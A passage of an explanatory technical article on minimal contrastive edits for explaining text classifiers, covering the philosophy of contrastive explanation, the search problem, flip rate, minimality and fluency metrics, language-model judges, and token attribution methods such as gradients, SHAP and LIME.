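# Minimal contrastive edits to text: how they are generated, searched for and measured

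## What a contrastive edit is and what it is meant to explain

A contrastive edit is a small change to a text that makes a text classifier switch from its original label to another chosen label. Researchers in natural language processing use such edits to explain single predictions. If a sentiment classifier labels a film review positive, and replacing two words turns the label negative, those words and their replacements partly explain why the label was positive rather than negative. The approach draws on a claim from the philosophy of explanation, that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. It combines this claim with an optimisation problem from work on tabular data such as loan applications.

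Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, gave the task its present form and illustrated it with a question from a multiple-choice reading test. In a letter, the writer tells Ann that she and her husband will meet Ann and her children at the train station. Asked how Ann's family will get to Linda's home, the model picks "by train". The edit that changes this answer to "on foot" replaces "the train station" with "your home on foot". It also changes "our town is small" to "our house is small", which probably has little to do with how the family travels.

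### Some terms

The classifier is the model whose prediction needs explaining, and it stays fixed throughout. In a multiple-choice test, the answer options serve as its labels. The contrast label is the label that the edit must make the classifier output.

A classifier of the kind discussed here first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more that represents the token in all later computation. Finally, the network outputs a raw score for each label, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If z_k is the logit of label k, the probability of k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j. The prediction is the label with the highest probability.

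A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes when each of the numbers it depends on changes slightly. The gradient of a logit with respect to a token's embedding therefore roughly measures how sensitive the prediction is to that token. Masked language models also come up constantly. Engineers train them by hiding some of the tokens in a text and having the network predict them from the words on both sides. Given "the film was ___ from start to finish", such a model proposes words that would fit the gap.

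### Why this rather than that

Van Fraassen (1980) argues in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. The same words can express different questions in different contexts. On his account, a why-question has a topic, which the asker takes to be true, and a contrast class, the set of alternatives against which the asker wants the topic explained.

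Which causes explain an event depends on the alternative it is compared with. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India, which a peasant blames on drought and a World Health Organization official blames on the government's failure to stock food. Both caused the famine, but the drought explains why it happened this year rather than in other years, while the lack of food stocks explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries. Lipton proposes that a good answer to "why E rather than F?" cites a cause of E that has no counterpart in the case of F. For example, an invitation from Monash University explains why a philosopher went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not invite him too.

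Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought these ideas to research on explainable AI after surveying more than 250 social science publications. He uses Lipton's terms "fact" for what happened and "foil" for what the asker expected or imagined instead. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since her being hot would explain either. Miller also stresses that a foil reduces how much an explanation has to cover. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to point out that the animal has six legs. A complete explanation of "beetle" would have to include every other cause too. Reading a bare "why P?" as "why P rather than not-P?" does not help, because that question also calls for all the causes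 of P.

Language processing took up contrastive explanation late. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) brought in the terms fact and foil, and noted that the field seldom discussed explanations of this form. Ross and colleagues then gave an example that shows what an edit adds. The question is "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", and the answer is "the drawer". If someone asks why the answer is not "on the bed", a sensible reply is that, of the two, only the drawer holds pillowcases that are not in use. That reply doesn't explain why the answer is not "in the laundry hamper", since pillowcases in a hamper are not in use either. The hamper is wrong because its pillowcases are dirty. Each reply corresponds to an edit of the question: deleting "not" changes the answer to "on the bed", and changing "clean" to "dirty"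 changes it to "in the laundry hamper". The two edits change different words, although both explain the same prediction.

Contrastive editing in effect replaces the question "Why P not Q?" with "How to change the answer from P to Q?", as Marasović states in *Contrastive Explanations of NLP Models*. Lipton's paper gives a reason to think this replacement is fair. Experimenters usually compare a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, such as a patient who fell ill with one who stayed well. Lipton regards this as a substitute for the comparison they would prefer, between the patient and the same patient in a nearby possible world. Experimenters can't make that comparison with a patient, but they can with a classifier, because the model stays the same and only the words differ.

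However, Lipton also notes that asking what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different is much vaguer than asking what follows from a given change. If a match had not lit, we can't tell whether anyone would have struck it. Similarly, countless texts would have received the contrast label. The search for an edit picks the one nearest the original, which is a choice about which answer is most useful rather than a finding about the classifier.

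Some philosophers doubt that explanation is entirely contrastive. According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people also ask plain questions of fact out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports Ruben's view that traditional theories can handle contrasts without any special apparatus. This dispute matters little for the use of edits, because the contrast label is always explicit. The practical difficulty is choosing that label when there are more than two, since a user may ask "why this label?" without naming an alternative. In their experiments, Ross and colleagues used the label to which the classifier gave the second-highest probability.

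Many papers call the edited text a "counterfactual", but some philosophers use that word for the foil. Miller distinguishes a foil, which is an outcome that did not happen, from a counterfactual, which is a situation in which a cause was absent or different. In those terms, the contrast label is the foil and the edited text is the counterfactual.

### The definition and the search problem

Let f be the classifier, x = (x₁, …, x_N) a text of N tokens, y = f(x) the original prediction, and y′ a contrast label different from y. An edit e maps x to a sequence e(x) = (x′₁, …, x′_M). Ross and colleagues call the edit contrastive if f(e(x)) = y′. The lengths M and N may differ, so an edit can insert and delete tokens as well as replace them.

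Taken alone, this definition is very permissive. Throwing away a positive review and putting an unrelated negative one in its place satisfies it and explains next to nothing. What makes an edit informative is that almost everything else stayed the same, and Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, build that into the problem itself:

minimise dist(x, x′) over all texts x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

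Here dist is some measure of how much has changed, such as the number of words that differ.

The formulation goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who had tabular data in mind. They wanted to tell people affected by automated decisions something useful without describing the inside of the model, for instance that a bank refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, looking for the x′ that minimises

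λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's numerical score and y′ the score wanted. The left-hand term penalises missing the target and the right-hand term penalises moving away from the original. They solve for x′ repeatedly, raising λ until the score comes close enough to the target. For d they recommend adding up the absolute changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, because this tends to change a few features and leave the rest alone.

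Wachter and colleagues say the closest earlier work in machine learning was on text. In 2013, Martens and Provost looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page "adult". Their method could only delete words, and it did not extend easily to adding them.

One of their experiments shows why the numerical method does not carry over to language. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. When they searched for the nearest student with an average predicted grade, the optimiser returned meaningless race values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, and keeping the closer result. In a text, every position is a discrete variable, like race, but with tens of thousands of possible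 values instead of two. A gradient can point towards a better embedding, but that embedding will almost never match an actual word.

Trying every possible edit is also infeasible. The film reviews that Ross and colleagues edited are about 230 tokens long. With a typical vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 11.5 million ways to replace one token in such a review and about 66 trillion ways to replace two, not counting insertions or deletions.

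Nearly all of those strings are also bad English, and the constrained problem as written has no term that rules them out. If a garbled sentence changes the prediction, the garbling itself may be the cause, so Ross and colleagues ask for fluent edits to keep inputs unlike any natural text from driving the result. Wachter and colleagues had earlier found the same problem in images, where barely visible changes produce a different label, apparently because the altered picture lies slightly outside the space of real pictures. They point out that a "closest possible world" must be possible as well as close.

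### What contrastive edits are not

Style transfer resembles contrastive editing, since it too can rewrite a negative review as a positive one. But it aims for a text that is in the new style throughout, so it has to change every phrase that carries the old style. Marasović gives the example of a review which complains that Sylvester Stallone has made some "crap" films, that this is one of the "worst", and that the story is "dull". A style-transfer system has to change all three words, whereas a contrastive edit can leave "dull" in place if the classifier's prediction has already changed. Style transfer also requires the labels to be styles, which a label such as "on foot" is not. Wang and colleagues treat the two tasks as one when a style-transfer method keeps its changes to a minimum.

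A highlight, the most common kind of explanation for text classifiers, marks the parts of an input that support the prediction. It usually doesn't specify the foil, and it can only include words already in the input. Ross and colleagues show why the second limitation matters by deliberately training a faulty reading-test model. In a tenth of the training examples, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer, so that the model would learn to rely on the phrase. The faulty model and a clean one both scored 84% on the test set, so accuracy did not reveal the fault. But 17.2% of the edits for the faulty model contained words from the phrase, often enough to raise suspicion, whereas highlights could have shown the phrase only in passages that already contained it.

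Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, are more similar to contrastive edits. Wachter and colleagues describe the standard definition for images as "a counterfactual by a different name". The difference is that an adversarial example must keep its true label, the one a competent reader would give. If the true label changed, the classifier was right to change its output. That is why attacks on text rely on paraphrases and synonyms. Ross and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot produce contrastive edits. They are right that a search limited to changes that preserve meaning can never delete the "not" from the pillowcase question, but their conclusion is too strong, since a synonym swap that yields the contrast label meets their own definition.

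In a human contrastive edit, a person makes small changes to a text until its true label is different. Researchers use the edited texts to test or train classifiers. An automatic contrastive edit is meant to explain a classifier, so it may or may not change the text's true label.

Wang and colleagues, however, hold that an edit should ideally change a human reader's judgement as well as the model's prediction, which would make any edit that changes only the prediction adversarial. This requirement is sensible when the edited texts will be used as training data, since a wrong label would teach the model something false, but it is a mistake to apply it to explanations. Wachter and colleagues compare a model's output to a belief, and a statement of the form "if q were false, S would not believe p" describes S, whether or not p is true. Somebody may trust a man because he is a Capricorn, and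 that explains the trust even though it has no bearing on his honesty. Ross and colleagues found a similar case in a film review that praises the acting, the characters and the comic moments, and ends with the score 7/10. Changing only the score, to 4/10, made the classifier output "negative". Most readers would still call the review positive because the praise remains, so a rule that the true label must change would have excluded an edit that showed how heavily this classifier relies on the score.

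## How an edit is scored: flip rate, minimality and fluency

Researchers score editing methods on flip rate, minimality and fluency. Changing a review's score from 7/10 to 4/10 is clearly a small edit, and the result still reads like a review, but most edits are harder to judge by eye, and there can be too many to read. The names of the measures are fairly standard but the formulas are not, so two papers that both report a flip rate may have counted different things.

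### Flip rate

For N test inputs, Ross and colleagues count the edits that reach the contrast label:

flip rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(e(xᵢ)) = y′ᵢ]

The term 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024), in *CEval*, a benchmark for comparing editing methods, count any change of label instead:

flip rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(e(xᵢ)) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

The two flip rate formulas agree when there are only two labels. With more, the loose formula, which counts any change of label, gives an equal or higher number than the strict one, which counts only changes to the contrast label. Suppose a classifier sorts news into world, sports, business and science, and the question is why it labelled an article "world" rather than "sports". An edit that produces "business" succeeds only under the loose formula, and it doesn't answer the question. The strict formula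 is therefore the right one for explanations. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses both criteria. Its method, iFlip, has a language model revise an edit until the classifier outputs the contrast label, but its flip rate formula counts any change.

Researchers who want edited texts as training data use another version of flip rate. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares the label of the edited text with the true label of the original. When a model assigns the label of the edited text, its ordinary mistakes also count as flips. If the model mislabels 10% of the originals, a method that returned every text unedited would have a flip rate of 10%.

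The flip rate also depends on whether it is calculated over all inputs or only over the edits a method generates. The survey by Wang and colleagues uses the generated edits, so a method that returns edits for half its inputs, all of them successful, would score 100% rather than 50%. Language models asked for an edit sometimes return only a full stop or a much shorter text, and *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports the share of usable outputs separately.

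Flip rates also depend on how hard the task is and how many attempts a method gets. Ross and colleagues aimed for the classifier's second choice, which is usually the easiest label to reach. Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, assigned the contrast label at random but allowed up to five edits per sentence. The iFlip paper uses flip@k, the share of inputs for which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds.

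A flip rate treats a near miss like a complete failure. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add the average change in the probability of the contrast label:

ΔP = (1/N) · Σ [p(y′ᵢ | e(xᵢ)) − p(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)]

Some papers treat a larger rise in the new label's probability as better. This is doubtful for explanations, because the smallest successful edit should take the classifier only just past the point where its label changes. On film reviews, Ross and colleagues' method changed every label and raised the probability by 0.91 on average. An adversarial attack changed 97% of the labels and raised the probability by 0.96, partly because its edits went further than they needed to.

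### Minimality

The usual measure of size is the Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. A program finds it by filling in a table. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of the original and the first j words of the edited text, then

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + 1[xᵢ ≠ x′ⱼ] }

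with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. The three options correspond to deleting a word, inserting a word, and keeping or substituting one. Ross and colleagues divide the final distance by the number of words in the original, so that long and short texts become comparable. They give the range as 0 to 1, but the ratio can exceed 1 when the edited text is longer than the original. Replacing nine words with twenty unrelated ones gives 20/9, or about 2.2. Nguyen and colleagues leave the distance undivided, so long reviews dominate their averages.

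Take the sentence "The acting was superb and I loved every minute", which has nine words. Suppose that a classifier labels it positive and labels each of these edited versions negative:

| Edit | Edited text | Distance | Distance / 9 | Share of original words lost | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The acting was dull and I hated every minute | 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| B | The acting was not superb and I loved every minute | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.66 |
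| C | I hated every minute and the acting was dull | 8 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0 |

Edit A substitutes two words, so its score is 2/9 = 0.22. Edit B inserts one word and scores 0.11. It is the smaller edit, but a reader would find it odder because the reviewer still loved every minute. Edit C uses the same words as A with the clauses swapped. Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving a phrase, so C has a distance of 8, almost as high as a complete rewrite.

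Papers often describe minimality as the share of tokens changed, but that phrase can refer to different measures. If it means the share of original words that no longer appear, B scores 0, because an insertion removes nothing. Counting characters can give different scores to edits that each replace one word. Turning "superb" into "dull" takes five character edits, while turning "loved" into "hated" takes three. Dobiczek and colleagues point out that a character distance depends on the length of the replacement words. They also compute a distance between parse trees, which counts the changes needed to turn one sentence's grammatical structure into the other's.

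BLEU, a measure from machine translation, calculates the shares of the edited text's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the original. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty if the edited text is shorter. For B the shares are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, which gives 0.66. For A they are 7/9, 4/8, 1/7 and 0/6, which gives zero because one share is zero. Two separate substitutions in a nine-word sentence therefore score no better than unrelated text. Smoothed versions of BLEU avoid the zero, but they still depend heavily on where the changes fall.

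Some papers replace word counts with a comparison of meaning. An encoder, which is a network that turns a whole text into a list of numbers, produces a vector u for the original and v for the edited text. Their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and it can rank edits differently from edit distance. The simplest encoders average one vector per word, and words that occur in similar contexts, such as "loved" and "hated" or "superb" and "dull", get similar vectors. If the vectors in each pair were identical, edit A would score 1, while the extra "not" would pull B slightly lower. Cosine similarity would then rank A as closer to the original, although edit distance ranks B as closer. It would also give A and C the same score, since they contain the same words. Modern encoders take word order and context into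 account, so the ranking in a real case has to be measured, but the weakness remains.

In one set of results in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), GPT-4's edits changed 97% to 99.6% of the labels while similarity stayed between 0.87 and 0.89. iFlip's results depended heavily on the task. With its largest language model and all types of feedback combined, it changed the label of every film review at an average similarity of 0.90. On news articles it changed 97.5% of the labels, but similarity was only 0.46. This is probably because a review whose verdict has reversed is still about the same film, whereas a sports story that has become a business story has a new subject. A similarity of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the verdict stayed the same. It doesn't mean that few words changed either, since a thorough paraphrase can score just as high. Edit distance is the more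 relevant measure of size, because someone reading an explanation has to look at each changed word. Its weakness is that it counts replacing "superb" with "excellent" the same as replacing it with "dull".

### Fluency

The most common automatic measure of fluency is perplexity under GPT-2, a 2019 language model that predicts each token from the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

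A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower values are supposed to mean more natural text.

A single jarring token raises perplexity much more in a short text than in a long one. Suppose every token in a text has a probability of 1/20, and an edit replaces one of them with a token whose probability is 1/2000, without affecting the probabilities of the others. Perplexity rises from 20 to about 33 in a nine-token sentence, but only to 20.4 in a 230-token review.

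Perplexity also depends on subject matter. Dobiczek and colleagues note that it reflects how likely the scoring model is to have met similar text during training, so an ordinary sentence from a central bank may score worse than a clumsy one about a film. Absolute values also differ between scoring models, although the same researchers found no major differences in their results when they tried others. A more serious problem arises when the method being scored also uses GPT-2. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that methods which use GPT-2 to discard bad edits often get better fluency scores than methods without such a filter, so a comparison between them may be biased.

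Ross and colleagues compare each edited text with its own original, which removes much of the effect of subject matter. They use T5, a model that learns to fill in hidden parts of a text. For a text of N tokens they make N copies, hide a different token in each, and average the model's loss:

L(x) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | all other tokens of x)

fluency = L(e(x)) / L(x)

The target is 1.0, which means the edited text is as predictable as the original. The calculation took 16.5 seconds on average for film reviews, longer than finding the edit.

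The full versions of their method scored between 0.966 and 0.981, which they take as a sign that the edits resemble the original data. But every average they report is below 1, so the edited texts were on average slightly easier to predict than the human-written ones. One likely reason is that the editor replaced unusual words with common ones, which lowers the loss. Versions that masked words at random, and so had to rewrite more of each text, scored even lower, between 0.928 and 0.958. This is consistent with the ratio falling as the editor writes more of the text. The editor was also a version of T5, so the scoring model was applied to text from a closely related model. Averaging can also hide deviations from 1, since edits scoring 0.7 and 1.3 average to 1.0. Reporting the average distance from 1 would avoid this.

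### Diversity, and which edits enter the average

Some methods return several edits per input, since different edits may reveal different reasons for the same prediction. The survey by Wang and colleagues defines the diversity of K edits as the average distance over all K(K−1)/2 pairs. Alternatives include Self-BLEU, the average BLEU score between pairs of edits (lower means more varied), and Distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences.

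Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between diversity and distance from the original. Part of the reason is that two edits close to the original must also be close to each other. If one edit is 2 words from the original and another is 1 word away, they can differ from each other by at most 3 words, as edits A and B above do. When diversity is measured in word edits, a method that makes smaller edits therefore has a lower maximum score, so a low score may only mean that the edits are small.

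Averaging distance over successful edits alone can make a method look worse because it succeeds on harder inputs. *CEval* and *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* both report distance only for edits that worked. Suppose there are four easy inputs and six hard ones. One method succeeds on the easy inputs by changing 10% of the words in each, but fails on the hard ones. A second method does equally well on the easy inputs and also succeeds on the hard ones by changing 40% of the words. The averages are 0.10 and 0.28, so the second method appears to make edits nearly three times as large, even though it does at least as well on every input.

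CREST, a method that masks words and fills the gaps, may have scored well on minimality in *CEval* because it often failed to change the label. The methods were tested on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. CREST's edits had the smallest average distance from the original text, 3.53 tokens, but changed the label in only 39% of cases. The adversarial attack averaged 4.85 tokens and changed the label in 94%. Comparing the methods only on inputs where both succeed would show whether CREST's edits really are smaller.

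### Do the measures agree with people?

The most direct test for text is the study by Dobiczek and colleagues. They took sentences from the US central bank's policy communications and used a classifier that labels each sentence hawkish (favouring tighter policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral. They then edited the sentences with three methods. PPLM steers a language model towards the contrast label as it generates text, Polyjuice uses a version of GPT-2 trained to write variations of a sentence, and RELITC masks words that matter to the classifier and fills the gaps. Native English speakers rated the fluency of edits to 100 sentences from 1 to 5, with five ratings for each edit. Central bank employees rated the edits to five of those sentences for fluency and plausibility.

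| Method | Perplexity (lower is better) | Fluency, non-experts | Fluency, experts | Plausibility, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 37 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Polyjuice | 91 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| RELITC | 101 | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

The perplexity ranking of the methods was the exact reverse of the ranking by both groups of raters. PPLM's edits were easier to predict than the originals, with an average perplexity ratio of 0.78. The experts complained mainly that its sentences broke off unfinished, which happens because PPLM stops at a fixed length. Perplexity is a poor measure of this problem because it scores each token only from the tokens before it, and every token in an unfinished sentence can be predictable.

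Across individual edits, the non-experts' fluency ratings had almost no correlation with perplexity (−0.06) or the perplexity ratio (−0.03). Their correlation with edit distance was somewhat stronger (−0.21), but that accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The experts' ratings had a correlation of −0.56 with edit distance, on a very small sample. Smaller edits may be rated more fluent because they leave most of a human-written sentence untouched.

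None of the measures tracked plausibility. The experts said that RELITC's edits were fluent but used technical terms incorrectly or contradicted the rest of the sentence. The researchers also computed an "implausibility" score, the average distance between the classifier's internal representation of an edited sentence and its representations of real sentences with the contrast label. By this score, PPLM's edits were the most plausible and Polyjuice's the least, the reverse of the experts' ranking.

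Larger studies of human ratings have used tabular data rather than text. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 167 people on 85 explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven automatic measures, including the number of features changed and the total size of the changes. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining more measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It is good evidence that no single measure can replace human judgement, but it does not rule out moderate correlations. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*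 (2025) uses ratings from 206 people, who scored 30 scenarios on eight qualities. Those scenarios also come from tabular data.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are expensive, so many researchers now ask a language model to score the edits. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) concludes from a new set of human ratings that language models can match human judgement with high accuracy. There is less evidence that this holds for edited text.

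Nguyen and colleagues had ChatGPT rate grammar, cohesiveness and fluency from 1 to 5. Edits by the language model Llama-2 got higher average marks than edits by people, and they also had lower perplexity under GPT-2. The researchers suggest that the bias of language models as judges needs more study. They also tested Mistral, a smaller open model, as a replacement for ChatGPT. The two models ranked the methods almost identically, but both could still be biased towards machine-written text. Mistral also gave higher marks to SNLI pairs whose second sentence follows from the first than to contradictory pairs. Nguyen and colleagues see this as a strength, but it could equally be a fault, because two contradictory sentences can both be fluent, and a judge that marks them down will penalise edits meant to turn a pair into a contradiction.

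These ratings may also explain why two studies disagree. Dobiczek and colleagues found that people rate smaller edits as more fluent, whereas in *CEval* Llama-2 made the largest edits to film reviews and received the best marks for quality. Dobiczek and colleagues attribute the difference to their specialist subject, but it may matter just as much that a language model gave the marks in *CEval*.

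Wang, Wang and Feldhus compared language-model judges with people directly, but with only three participants and ten news articles. Agreement between the people and the models was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Both groups clearly preferred iFlip to two other methods. The groups ranked those two methods differently on all three qualities they rated, but the gaps between the methods were small relative to the spread of the ratings.

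It is hard to judge whether an edit has changed the true label. *Truth or Twist?* had 90 native English speakers label edited texts and compared the resulting flip rates with those from 15 judge models. Even the best type of judge was off by 22.78 percentage points on average. The direction of the errors varied by dataset. For SNLI, every edit in the sample had changed the true label according to the participants, while the judges' rates were 14 to 62 points lower. For short film reviews, the judges nearly always counted more flips than people did. Models fine-tuned on the task were the most accurate on ordinary test data, but their flip rates often matched the participants' poorly. The participants' labels were also uncertain, since agreement between them was only moderate (0.55 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance).

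These errors matter for edits used as training data. An edit that explains a classifier needs no judge, because the classifier's output shows whether the edit worked. For explanations, flip rate is therefore the most reliable of the three measures, as long as it counts only edits that reach the contrast label.

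## Choosing which words to change

An editing method can't try every possible edit, so it first has to decide which parts of the original to replace. Most methods score every token by how much it affects the classifier's output, which researchers call attribution, and change the highest-scoring tokens first. There are more than 10³¹ ways to pick 23 tokens out of a 230-token film review, but a ranking leaves only one set to try, the top 23. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, some methods change a fixed number of tokens, some change every token that scores above a threshold, and some adjust the number as they go.

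### Gradient attribution

Ross and colleagues rank tokens by gradient. If xᵢ is the embedding of token i and z is the logit of a label, differentiating z with respect to xᵢ gives one slope for each number in the embedding. The token's score is the L1 norm of these slopes, which is the sum of their absolute values:

sᵢ = Σⱼ |∂z / ∂xᵢⱼ|

The method masks the n% of tokens with the highest scores. It replaces each run of adjacent masked tokens with a single placeholder, so the editor can write a replacement of a different length. In the letter to Ann, replacing "the train station" with one placeholder lets the editor write "your home on foot".

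Suppose a toy classifier uses two-dimensional embeddings and labels the text "overlong but gripping" positive. The gradients below are of the positive logit.

| Token | Gradient | L1 norm | Signed sum | Embedding | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| overlong | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.7 | 0.1 | (−1, 1) | −0.7 |
| but | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 |
| gripping | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.1 | 1.1 | (1, 1) | 1.1 |

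By L1 norm, "gripping" is the first token to mask and "overlong" the second. Adding the signed slopes puts "overlong" last instead, because 0.4 and −0.3 nearly cancel. The signed sum only estimates the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same small amount, a change with no particular meaning, so it isn't a better score. But the L1 norm discards the signs, so a gradient of (−0.4, 0.3) would also have a norm of 0.7.

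Gradient × input gives a more useful sign. It multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the token's embedding and adds the results. Here "overlong" scores −0.7, so the word counts against the positive label. The norm doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the label.

Selecting a word that counts against the prediction would be a serious fault in a highlight, which is supposed to show what supports the prediction. It matters less for an edit, because an editor can make a positive review negative by strengthening its complaints as well as by removing its praise. Replacing "overlong" with "unbearable" might be enough. A signed ranking would put "overlong" at the bottom of the list and miss that option. However, masking "overlong" doesn't help if the editor fills the gap with another mild complaint, because this makes the edit larger without bringing the label closer to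 changing.

With more than two labels, the choice of which logit to differentiate also matters. Ross and colleagues use the logit of a single label. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) subtracts the contrast label's output from the original label's and differentiates the result. If a word in a news article raises the scores for "world" and "sports" equally, its two gradients cancel and it scores zero. That is the right result for someone asking why the label was "world" rather than "sports", whereas the gradient of the "world" logit alone would rank the word highly.

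### Other ways to rank words

Gradients require access to the classifier's weights, which a company that sells predictions over the internet usually doesn't provide. Leave-one-out needs only the output. It deletes one token at a time and records how much the label's probability falls:

sᵢ = p(y | x) − p(y | x without token i)

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use a variant called erasure, which sets the token's embedding to zeros instead of deleting the token. Gradient × input gives a linear estimate of how much erasing the token would change the classifier's output, without running the classifier again.

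Leave-one-out fails when words duplicate each other. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "gripping", and the probability of "positive" is 0.9 if either word is present and 0.2 if neither is. Deleting just one of them leaves the probability at 0.9, so both score 0. SHAP avoids this by using Shapley values from game theory, which average each word's contribution over every order in which the words could be added. Each of the two words contributes 0.7 when it is added before the other and nothing when it is added after, so each scores 0.35.

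Exact Shapley values for N tokens require up to 2^N runs of the classifier, so in practice SHAP estimates them from a sample of those runs. LIME, an earlier method, also creates many copies of the text with random tokens missing. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which tokens remain, and each token's weight in that model is its score. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) explains that LIME sets how much each copy counts by a rule of thumb, while SHAP derives this from Shapley values.

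LIME's copies lack half their tokens on average, according to *Double Trouble* (2021), and many are badly ungrammatical. The scores therefore depend partly on how the classifier reacts to ungrammatical text. In that study, filling the gaps with plausible words from a masked language model improved LIME but not leave-one-out, which removes only one word at a time.

Integrated gradients is a compromise between a single gradient and many altered copies. A gradient can be close to zero even for an important word if the classifier is already so confident that small changes make no difference. Integrated gradients therefore starts from an uninformative baseline b, such as a zero vector for every token, moves towards the real text in m steps, and averages the gradients along the way:

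sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇z(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1, …, m

where ∇z is the gradient with respect to token i.

Attention is the option that takes the least computation for transformers, the type of network behind most current classifiers. At each layer, a transformer updates a token's representation with a weighted mix of information from the other tokens, and these weights are called attention. *TIGTEC* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2023) ranks words by the attention they receive in the last layer from the special token on which the classifier bases its prediction. The network computes these weights anyway, but they are never negative and don't depend on the contrast label.

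The table compares the methods by how much access to the classifier they need and how much computation they use. A forward pass is one run of the classifier, and a backward pass is the calculation after it that produces the gradients.

| Method | Access needed | Cost for N tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient × input | Weights | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | m forward and m backward passes |
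| Attention | Attention weights | 1 forward pass |
| Leave-one-out | Output probabilities | N + 1 forward passes |
| LIME, SHAP | Output probabilities | 1 forward pass per altered copy, often hundreds |
| Word statistics, parser | None | No passes |

A search may need a new ranking for every candidate it extends, so the computation adds up. After the first round, each round of Ross and colleagues' search uses 180 forward passes to check edits and 3 backward passes to rank tokens, one for each of three candidates. For a 230-token review, ranking by leave-one-out would replace those 3 backward passes with about 690 more forward passes.

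The selectors in the last row don't use the classifier. Some score words or short phrases by how often they occur in a collection of texts, usually giving less weight to words that are common everywhere. Others use a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to find adjectives and verbs for sentiment tasks, or subjects and objects for tasks that depend on who did what. These selectors need little computation, but they pick the same words whichever classifier is being explained. A selector limited to adjectives and verbs would not have chosen the 7/10 in the film review, even though changing that score alone changed the label.

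### Which ranking gives the smallest edits

Ross and colleagues compared gradient masking with random masking on film reviews (IMDB), newsgroup posts sorted into six topics (Newsgroups) and the multiple-choice reading test (RACE). These are the results when the classifier's own predictions served as labels for training the editor:

| Dataset | Minimality, gradient | Minimality, random | Flip rate, gradient | Flip rate, random |
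|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.173 | 0.257 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroups | 0.261 | 0.378 | 0.992 | 0.968 |
| RACE | 0.331 | 0.440 | 0.915 | 0.799 |

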